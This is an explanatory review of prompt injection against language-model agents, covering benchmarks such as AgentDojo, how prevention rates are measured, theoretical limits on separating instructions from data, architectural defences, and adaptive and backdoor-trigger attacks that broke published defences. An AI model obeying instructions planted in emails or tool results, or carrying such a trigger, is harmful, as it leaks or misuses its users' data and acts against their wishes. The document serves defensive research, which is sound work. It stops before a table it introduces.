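# Prompt injection: achievable prevention rates and architectural defences

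## Prompt injection and how prevention is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model should only process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The name dates from 2022, when programmers found that a sentence inside a passage for translation could make GPT-3 stop translating and do something else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves the text where the model will later retrieve it instead of addressing the model directly.

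How much an attacker gains depends on what the software can do. A program that only translates can at worst print a wrong translation. An agent, a language model that acts through tools, can do much more harm because its output includes tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out, such as requests to send a message or run code.

An email assistant can read a user's inbox, search their files and send mail. The user asks it to summarise the morning's unread messages. One of them is from a stranger and looks like a routine note from a supplier. It also contains an instruction, perhaps in a comment that mail programs do not display, for any assistant handling the mail to find the user's contracts and forward them to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant searches the files, sends the contracts and then writes the summary. The stranger needs only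 the user's email address, not a password or access to the model.

### One sequence of tokens

The assistant can fail in this way because of how a language model takes in text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a vector that often has several thousand entries. A standard model has one embedding per token, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, so a word like "forward" enters as the same vector whether the user or the stranger typed it.

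The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a step called attention compares a token's vector with the vectors of the tokens before it, and mixes in information from those that match best. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the score for tokens i and j as

a_ij = (h_i · h_j) / √d

where h_i and h_j are the two vectors and d is the number of entries in each. Real models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices and also take account of position, but no term records who wrote either token. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

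Everything meant to influence the output has to go into that sequence. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write the whole operation as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that sets the task, d is the data, and the double bar means that the software joins the two strings end to end. For the email assistant, p holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model's first output is a tool call to read the inbox. The software runs the call and adds the messages, including the stranger's, to the end of the sequence. The next output depends on all of this text, and may be the start of a summary or a tool call that searches the files.

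Developers mark the parts of a model's input with a chat template, the fixed format in which the model expects a conversation. The template puts special tokens around the developer's text, the user's text and tool results, and developers train models to give tool results the least authority. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) stress in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the model's architecture does not separate the parts.

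Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much weight the markers carry. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker was present. They then wrapped an entire chat about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, in user markers. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being the user's words, so style had outweighed the marker. That was one conversation with one open model, though they found the same pattern in others. A model may therefore internally treat an email that sounds like the user as the user's words, whatever marker surrounds it.

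### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The email attack is indirect because a third party's text reaches the model through a tool. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make a shop's chatbot print its confidential settings.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user is the adversary and tries to get past a model's safety training to obtain content the model would normally refuse to produce. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. Jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second*, while injections harm particular users through leaked data, altered files or messages sent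 in their name. The user of the email assistant is the victim of the attack, and refusing that user's request would protect the contracts only by making the assistant useless.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) accept that a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a more trusted role. Jacob and colleagues exclude cases in which the assistant only repeats false information. If a stranger's email gives a wrong delivery date and the assistant includes it in the summary, the assistant has still done its task.

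An assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email, because users want help with messages that ask them to do things such as fill in a form by Friday. A defence therefore has to let helpful instructions through while blocking an attacker's. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn, a 2026 test of defences for agents, includes helpful instructions from third parties partly for this reason.

### AgentDojo

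Much of the evidence on agents comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) call it the most popular benchmark of its kind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. It has four simulated environments filled with invented emails, files, bank transactions and similar data. Each environment has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Every pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same environment is one security case.

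| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions have more than 900 pairs, by the count of Hofer and colleagues.

The attack text goes into placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Every user task comes with a list of up to 18 tool calls that would solve it, so the builders can put the injection in something the agent will open. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated environment for changes, such as whether a message was sent or money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might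 also fool the judge.

They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing on the attacker's behalf.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

These names can mean different things in different papers. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also has a score called "utility under attack", but there an email assistant that forwards the contracts and then writes a good summary gets full marks because it completed the user's task, whereas in AgentDojo it gets none.

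Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add attacks, and warned that a fixed set would soon be of limited use. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how staff fixed bugs in the scenarios and wrote new attacker goals, such as running a program from an unknown web address. The warning still proved right. Kurakin and colleagues report that by 2026 frontier models had saturated AgentDojo and other benchmarks with fixed attacks, so a near-perfect score there no longer distinguishes a strong defence from a mediocre one.

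### What a prevention rate has to state

The prevention rate is one minus the attack success rate. Let G_s equal 1 if the attacker reaches the goal in scenario s and 0 otherwise. Over N scenarios,

prevention rate = 1 − (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_N) / N

Kurakin and colleagues call the same quantity the Attack Resistance Rate. It is simple to calculate, but its meaning depends on the choice of attacker, scenarios and test for success.

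Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the model's weights and can compute with them, those who can send inputs and see the probabilities of the outputs, and those who see only the final text. Hofer and colleagues add a separate factor, the attacker's knowledge of the victim. An attacker might know that a particular user asks for a summary every morning, or only that someone uses an email assistant. Even small details can affect the success rate. In AgentDojo's original tests on GPT-4o, an attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed neither the user nor the model by name, 47.7% when it named both correctly, and 23.2% when it got the user's name wrong.

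The attacker's effort affects the measured prevention rate more than the attacker's access does. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence under test. The attacker revises an adaptive attack in response to the defence, usually over many attempts. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's email and file tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, a prevention rate of 89%. Red teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) then used some of the user tasks to write new attacks for that model and tried them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, which lowered the prevention rate to 19%.

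Computer security has long evaluated defences by assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues want the same convention for language models. A defence that can be broken by a day's work on a cluster of processors is not secure in the sense that a cipher is. Static tests are still modestly useful, since a defence that fails one is certainly weak.

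The measured success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. CAISI reported an average of 57% across five goals, but the rates for individual goals varied widely, as did the harm each would cause. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was among both the more likely outcomes and the worst. A model may also refuse a harmful request, such as emailing a password, because it looks criminal, even if the model cannot tell a stranger's instruction from its user's. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose goals that are harmless but irrelevant to the user's task. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the injected text asks for an entry in a health log. This isolates the ability to ignore outsiders' instructions, but a low prevention rate on such a test should not be taken as the rate at which real thefts would succeed.

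Measured rates also depend on what counts as a successful attack. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful once it gets past the filter and reaches the model, whether or not the model acts on it. Benchmarks can also contain errors. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one benchmark and found that its software recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, without checking what the agent used it for. An email assistant that sent a harmless reply would therefore be recorded as having leaked the contracts. Rescoring the same recorded runs with the arguments of each tool call included lowered the attack success rate from 21.7% to 1.2%. The benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts but still counted every one as an attack, which can make a defence look better than it is. One audit cannot show how common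 such faults are, but none of these would have been visible in the published percentages.

The measured rate also depends on whether the denominator counts attempts or scenarios. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write and refine attacks against itself. In one version it wrote a separate attack for each pair of user task and attacker goal, and in the other it wrote a single wrapper for many pairs. They ran each version four times independently and tried each resulting text six times. The two versions succeeded in 4.5% and 4.7% of trials, but the first broke about 14% of pairs at least once and the second 30%. In a public contest that CAISI helped analyse, which drew more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, the share of attempts that succeeded is likewise a different statistic from the share of models that were broken.

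A prevention rate should be reported with a measure of utility, because an assistant that never opens an email has a prevention rate of 100%. Utility should preferably be measured both with and without attacks. Shaw argues that utility on harmless tasks alone cannot distinguish a defence that blocks an attack while letting the agent complete the user's task from one that blocks it by stopping the agent from working.

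### Repeated attempts

Suppose the stranger's message works 1% of the time, a prevention rate of 99%, and the stranger sends 100 of them. If each is an independent draw, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, and so

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Over 100 messages, the stranger has a 63% chance of getting the contracts. The chance reaches 50% after 69 messages. To reduce the risk over 100 messages to 1%, the defence would have to stop about 9,999 in every 10,000 messages.

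Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. CAISI repeated each of its attacks 25 times, and the average success rate over the five goals rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, all 25 would have failed in fewer than one case in a billion. They failed in a fifth of cases, presumably because some combinations of model, task and attack text almost always fail and others almost always succeed, so repetition makes little difference to either.

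A better model gives each scenario its own success probability, unknown in advance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, drawing the probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The shape of the curve strongly affects how many scenarios break under repeated attempts, even if the average success rate per attempt stays at 1%. If every scenario has a success rate of exactly 1%, 100 attempts break 63% of them. If one scenario in a hundred always breaks and the rest never do, 100 attempts break 1%. A beta distribution with the same average but most of its weight close to zero (parameters 0.1 and 9.9) gives about 22%. The single-attempt rate is the same in all three cases, so an evaluator has to run repeated attempts to distinguish them.

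That calculation assumes the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. The stranger can open an account with the same email assistant, test messages on it and keep whatever works, which would make the hundredth attempt much more dangerous than the first. Evaluators should therefore report both the number of attempts and how the attacker used them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks evaluators to publish the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping, and to give the unmodified request as many tries as the attack had. Without equal tries, the attack may get credit for successes that repeating the unmodified request would also have produced.

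### Rare attacks and false alarms

Many defences are detectors, which scan untrusted content (any text that an attacker could have written) and flag what looks like an injection. When attacks are rare, most of the content a detector flags can be harmless. For example, if 1,000 of a million web pages are hostile, a detector that catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 990 hostile pages and 9,990 harmless ones.

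| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless pages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All pages | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses ten attacks. Of its 10,980 alarms, 990 are real (9%). If the software blocks every page the detector flags, users lose nearly 10,000 good pages. If it asks a person to check each one, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and that person will probably soon stop looking carefully.

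This problem doesn't show up on a test set that is half hostile, where 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. For 91% of its alarms to be real among the million pages, the detector would have to flag only one harmless page in 10,000, and with most detectors a stricter threshold also lets more attacks past. In the first AgentDojo experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues ran a detector on every tool result and stopped the agent whenever it flagged something. It flagged so much harmless material that utility fell sharply.

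The ten missed pages share some feature that the detector does not pick up. An attacker who can test pages against the detector will find that feature and write more pages that have it. The 99% figure applies only to the mix of attacks in the test, which an adaptive attacker will change.

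## Theoretical limits on separating instructions from data

No benchmark can establish that a defence stops every attack, because nobody can test every email a stranger might write. A proof could settle the question. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) tries to prove that no ordinary transformer can guarantee perfect prevention through its internal workings alone. Much of the argument holds, but its last step does not follow from the others. The property the paper tries to rule out is related to noninterference, a definition of security from 1982, but is weaker.

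### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted a definition of security that would apply to any system, whatever its design. They treat a computer as a machine with users, commands and internal states. Each command may move the machine to a new state, and what a user sees depends on the state. Let w be any sequence of commands from any mix of users, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees at the end of it. A group of users G does not interfere with u if

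out(w, u) = out(w with all of G's commands deleted, u)

for every possible sequence w. User u then sees the same thing whether or not anyone in G ever touched the machine.

The definition also works for particular commands. Suppose that the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file do not interfere with u, and that the file did not exist at the start. The machine will then always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever other users have done with those commands. A system cannot have 99% noninterference, because the equation has to hold for every sequence and one counterexample refutes it.

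For the email assistant, G is the stranger, and the user wants to protect the tool calls. Noninterference would mean that the assistant makes the same tool calls whatever the stranger writes. This is the right requirement for forwarding contracts, but not for the summary, which has to change when the emails change. A designer therefore has to choose which outputs to protect. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for such choices. One of their example policies lets two groups communicate, but only through a named channel.

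### Semantic-Faithful Control

Pant and colleagues want to protect what they call control-authoritative outputs. These are the model's decisions to refuse a request, authorise a tool call, route a request to a policy or write to memory. Full noninterference would be too strict even here, since a model may need to refuse a request because of what it says. They therefore let these decisions depend on what the untrusted text means, but not on how its author encoded it. Let s be the trusted text, u and u′ two untrusted texts, and C(s || u) the probabilities that the model gives to each control decision. The model satisfies Semantic-Faithful Control (SFC) if, for every s, u and u′,

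u and u′ mean the same ⇒ C(s || u) = C(s || u′)

Pant and colleagues count two texts as having the same meaning if they differ only in encoding, for instance if one uses look-alike letters from another alphabet or has a meaningless string at the end. Existing models violate SFC. Pant and colleagues cite the suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, which look like gibberish and turn refusals into compliance.

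But SFC and resistance to prompt injection are different properties, and an assistant can have one without the other. An assistant that forwards the contracts whenever a stranger asks, in any language or encoding, satisfies SFC because it responds to the same meaning in the same way. Another assistant might ignore all orders from strangers, yet add a meeting to the calendar when an invitation is in plain text and not when it is in an unusual encoding. That violates SFC but gives an attacker nothing. Pant and colleagues call SFC a minimal requirement for agents, and their corollary infers from "no perfect SFC" that there is "no perfect prompt-injection prevention" without a separate proof, which these two examples show is needed.

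### The argument for inseparability

The proof starts with provenance, the record of which source each piece of input came from. Imagine someone who sees a single internal vector from the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The best possible guesser is wrong with probability

error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose the vector can take only two values, A and B. Trusted text produces A 99% of the time and untrusted text produces A 1% of the time, so TV is 0.98. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" on seeing A and "untrusted" on seeing B, which is wrong 1% of the time, in agreement with the formula.

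The two distributions must overlap at the model's input, because a word such as "forward" has the same embedding whoever typed it. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages. They assume, without proof, that there is also an overlap between vectors deeper in the model, which carry context as well.

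The next step traces how untrusted text reaches the control decisions. In each attention step the model computes a new vector at position c as a weighted sum, which splits into two parts:

h_c = Σ (trusted j) α_cj V h_j + Σ (untrusted j) α_cj V h_j

Here α_cj is the share of attention that position c gives to token j, and V is a learned matrix. Standard attention never gives a readable token a share of exactly zero, so the second sum is always present. If every token of the email had a share of zero, the model could not summarise it.

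Finally, an attacker can rewrite one message in an enormous number of ways, and each version enters the model as a different sequence of vectors. Training covers only finitely many of these versions, and correct behaviour on them does not guarantee correct behaviour on others. Pant and colleagues therefore conclude that no defence working entirely inside the shared computation can guarantee SFC.

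### From "no guarantee" to "must fail"

That conclusion is sound if a guarantee has to come from training examples. However, the proof ends with a stronger claim, that the SFC equation fails on an unseen message because there is no guarantee that it holds there. The introduction also includes the claim that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible. Neither claim follows from the argument. A program that adds whole numbers can be correct on infinitely many sums even if its author has tested only twenty, and someone can prove it correct by reading the code. A trained model is also a fixed program, and nothing in the argument rules out proving it correct from its weights, however hard that may be for a large model.

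One could even design a transformer that meets the theorem's conditions and satisfies SFC. Its decision about tool calls could depend only on the first token of the developer's text, while the email's content fills other entries of the same vectors, which the decision ignores. The email receives attention and the training data is finite, but no rewriting of the email changes the decision. This model would be a poor assistant, but it is a counterexample to any claim that all transformers meeting the conditions violate SFC.

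A further proposition from Pant and colleagues does not establish that an attacker can move the control probabilities far enough to matter. They assume that the model does not ignore the email in this way, and conclude that almost any change in the relevant internal vectors will change those probabilities. But SFC requires exact equality, so a model violates it even if rewriting an email only raises the chance of forwarding the contracts from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, which gives the user little to worry about. "Almost any" also refers to continuous changes, while text can produce only a discrete set of vectors, all of which could be exceptions.

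The assumption about deeper layers is also doubtful. Pant and colleagues list it among conditions that they say the main theorem does not need, but they use it in the proof. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all parameter settings, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token, and that standard training preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. In exact arithmetic, then, the vector at any position identifies all the text up to that point, including the chat template's markers.

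Pant and colleagues treat the markers as forgeable, which is true wherever an outsider can type them. Ye and colleagues say that the provider controls modern markers. If outsiders can't write them, no vector from an email ever matches one from the user's message, so TV is 1 and the guesser's error is zero, contrary to the assumption.

This doesn't make the model safe, because rounding can merge vectors that differ very slightly, and a model can carry information without using it. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh the markers, and that attacks succeeded more often the more strongly a model mistook the injected text for the user's. Current models may fail less because they lose track of who wrote the text than because they rely on other cues. Better training or design could reduce this reliance.

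Another problem with the theorem is that Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE, the design in which Zverev and colleagues rotate the embeddings of data tokens, because an attacker can't forge the rotation. The rotation helps with recovering provenance, but the rotated vectors still enter attention and the training data is still finite, so the other two steps of the argument apply to ASIDE exactly as they do to an ordinary transformer. Pant and colleagues make the same objection to position markers, arguing that even perfect knowledge of where each token came from would not keep untrusted content out of the positions that generate output. If that objection is sound, the theorem should cover ASIDE too.

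### What the measurements show

Pant and colleagues looked for the assumed overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They took 300 texts from the system-prompt collections and 300 user messages, averaged the internal vectors for each text, and compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that grows as two samples become easier to tell apart. MMD was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret this as substantial overlap throughout. However, MMD is not total variation distance, so it cannot be used in the error formula. Because MMD blurs nearby points, two distributions with no overlap can have a low score. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of provenance.

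Pant and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the system prompt of a financial chatbot with strict rules and trying five known attack techniques on each. Both models refused all five, but their replies changed in length and wording. Pant and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the attack text reached the relevant computation. They concede that the changes are not strictly violations of SFC, because both models still refused.

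Ten refusals don't show that the models are secure either. Even if the attempts were independent, ten attempts that each had a 26% chance of success would all fail about one time in twenty. Pant and colleagues also point to abliteration, an edit to a model's weights that removes much of its tendency to refuse. This is weak evidence about injection, because an attacker who can only send an email can't edit the weights.

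### Limits on filters outside the model

Other researchers have looked for limits on filters for a model's inputs or outputs. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter can judge a model's output by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So no filter can always tell whether code from a model is malicious. They acknowledge that the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which real computers lack.

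Their second argument also covers outputs of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. A user can tell the model to use a reversible code to turn a forbidden text into a permitted one, which the user then decodes. If the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows, any permitted text might be an encoded forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. Users can also request harmless pieces of a forbidden text in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards.

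The argument about codes also applies to the stolen contracts. A filter that searches outgoing mail for confidential wording will miss them if the injected instruction has the assistant encode them first. A rule that allows mail only to approved addresses would block the message regardless of its content. Glukhov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend access controls and monitoring from computer security over better classifiers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to the actions a program takes while it runs, and offers a related solution. If the system accepts only programs that must halt within a number of steps computable from their text, a checker can run each one and record what it does.

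In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can work for all models. Their attack hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and then obeys the instruction, while the faster filter can't distinguish the puzzle from innocent text. The proof uses a model that they constructed for the purpose and whose behaviour they call contrived, and it leaves open how well a filter can protect any particular model.

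In *The Defense Trilemma* (April 2026), Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues prove a limit on wrappers that rewrite each input before the model sees it. If the prompts form a connected space, no such wrapper can at once be continuous, preserve utility and make every output safe. Continuity means that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to its rewritten version. A continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave prompts on the border of safety unchanged, and it can barely change those just beyond it. A filter that blocks some messages outright is not continuous, but Bhatt and colleagues prove parallel results for discrete inputs. Their results do not cover training, new architectures or defences that sacrifice some utility. Two months after the paper appeared, Pant and colleagues described their own theorem as, to their knowledge, the first impossibility result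 specific to prompt injection.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved more broadly, in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, that for almost all parameter settings, a GPT-style transformer can produce any output from some input. If that held for emails, every assistant would be vulnerable to some email. But the inputs in the proof are arbitrary vectors, most of which no text can produce, and the proof gives no practical way to find them. An attacker also controls only one email in a longer input.

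Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, make the argument closest to that of Pant and colleagues. They argue that if a system distinguishes commands from data by content alone, some text will make it treat data as a command "with non-zero probability". They only sketch a proof, and the claim is weak, since a model that samples its output gives almost any action a non-zero probability even without an attack. Their more useful point is that training can't provide a deterministic guarantee, though the attack success rate could still be very low.

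### Architectures outside the theorem

Pant and colleagues name three kinds of architecture that their theorem does not cover. A system can process trusted and untrusted text with separate encoders that connect only through a restricted interface. It can use typed attention or fixed masks so that untrusted tokens cannot feed into trusted computation. Or it can leave tool permissions to ordinary software outside the model.

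Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, gives an example of masking. Each token carries a cryptographic signature of its source, and a hard limit on attention keeps less trusted tokens from influencing more trusted ones. But *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) points out that the step that generates the output in this design still reads untrusted text. If the output can include tool calls, an injection can still influence them. *What the Model Cannot See* achieves a stricter guarantee by hiding a chosen stretch of text from the model. For a given position and length, the content of the hidden text cannot affect the model's computation on the rest. This is noninterference, but it also prevents an assistant from doing tasks that require the hidden text, such as summarising an email.

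There is also a positive theorem for control outside the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from that value inherits the label. A conversation with the model takes on the labels of all its messages. Once the model has read the stranger's email, the software therefore treats its replies as untrusted, even if they look harmless, and a tool can check the label before it acts. The proof does not assume that the model resists injection.

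Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Because language models are random, the theorem guarantees that untrusted input cannot change the probability of each protected output. It does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted values, so the language has a command, "endorse", that marks such a value as trusted. Endorsing a value weakens the guarantee about who can influence an action but not the guarantee about secrets, and a reviewer can find every use of the command in a program. This does not contradict Pant and colleagues, because the model no longer makes the protected decision.

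### Hijacked instructions and false content

Even if no email can cause a tool call, an email can still put false information in the assistant's summary. Noninterference would require the summary to be the same for every email. Any useful summary depends on the email's content, so it can include a false delivery date even when the assistant obeys only the user.

Bhattarai and Vu make a related distinction between authorisation security, which prevents actions that the user or the context does not permit, and overall safety, which would prevent all harm. Their proposed architecture aims only at authorisation security, and they note that someone with permission to send email can still send harmful content.

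False content is more dangerous when the assistant acts on it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and an attacker has sent one with the wrong account number. The assistant makes the tool call the user wanted, but with the attacker's account number. The attacker may not need to inject an instruction, since the false number is enough. A defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance would let this payment through. *The Devil is in the Context*, a 2026 classification of injection attacks, separates injections that aim to change an agent's actions from those that aim to change only the arguments or outputs.

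*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing the real agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent would not also leak. If the user asks for one file to be sent to a supplier, both agents reveal that file, so sending it does not count as a failure of the defence. The defence fails if instructions in the supplier's email cause the real agent to attach the contracts as well. This test covers only leaks of the user's data. To detect a false account number, someone would have to compare it with a record that the attacker could not have written.

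## Defences added to standard transformers, and how adaptive attackers broke them

Most published defences leave the transformer's design unchanged and try to make attacks fail more often, by changing the prompt, training the model further or adding a check around it. They don't attempt to guarantee that attacks will fail. Many had attack success rates close to zero when their designers tested them on fixed attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of these defences with methods that adapt to the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

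### How each kind of defence works

Prompting defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting, from 2024, marks the retrieved text, for example with delimiters or an encoding, and adds an instruction to treat marked text as data. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The email assistant would receive the request for a summary, then the messages, then the request again, so the stranger's instruction would no longer come last. Both methods are easy to add, but their instructions sit in the same sequence as the attacker's, and nothing forces the model to follow them over the attacker's.

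Training defences try to build that preference into the weights. The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text and trains the model to obey the higher-ranked one when two conflict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both use it, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*. StruQ and SecAlign are academic methods with the same aim. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, write out what each one optimises. Every training input x contains a real instruction, some data, and an injected instruction at the end of the data. StruQ trains the model to produce y_w, the response to the real instruction, by minimising

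−Σ log P(y_w | x)

SecAlign also uses y_l, the response to the injected instruction, and minimises

−Σ log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, 0.1 in their experiments. The loss falls as the right response becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely, each compared with the frozen copy. In a phishing test on Llama 3 8B, a fixed attack that combines several known tricks succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 99.6% with sandwiching, 39.4% with StruQ and 0% with SecAlign. They then poisoned 2% of the data used for an earlier stage of training, so that the model would obey any instruction between two copies of a trigger phrase. SecAlign did not remove this behaviour, and attacks with the trigger succeeded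 about 98% of the time on all three models they tried. That attack requires access to the training data, which an attacker who can only send emails does not have.

With DefensiveTokens, the provider trains five extra vectors without changing the model's weights, and developers can choose whether to put them before the input. With the vectors, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four small models. When the attacker could use the model's weights to compute attacks, the success rate was 48.8%, compared with 95.2% without the defence.

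Some detectors, such as PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and Protect AI's, are built on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary service that also detects prompt injections.

Hidden-test defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. If the email assistant forwards the contracts in both runs, the instruction almost certainly came from an email.

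### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested all the defences above except the instruction hierarchy and DefensiveTokens. For SecAlign they used Meta SecAlign, a later version. They also tested two defences against jailbreaks, an optimised system prompt called RPO and a training method called Circuit Breakers. Every attack was a loop that proposes some texts, scores them, keeps the best and revises them. They ran the loop in four ways:

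- Gradient attacks use the model's weights to work out which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on text and used them only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes. For each example, the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts.
- Search has one language model rewrite the most promising texts while another scores the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
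- In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

Meta SecAlign, a retrained Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search attack raised this to 96%, compared with 100% on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The retraining also increased the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

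Attack success rates against Spotlighting and sandwiching rose from as little as 1% to 95% or more, but the two figures describe different conditions. The 1% matches Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time before anyone adapted it. On GPT-5 Mini, the search reached only 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against sandwiching, though Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break that model too.

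The table gives results for 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace environments. The last column is the share of user tasks the agent solved across the whole benchmark.

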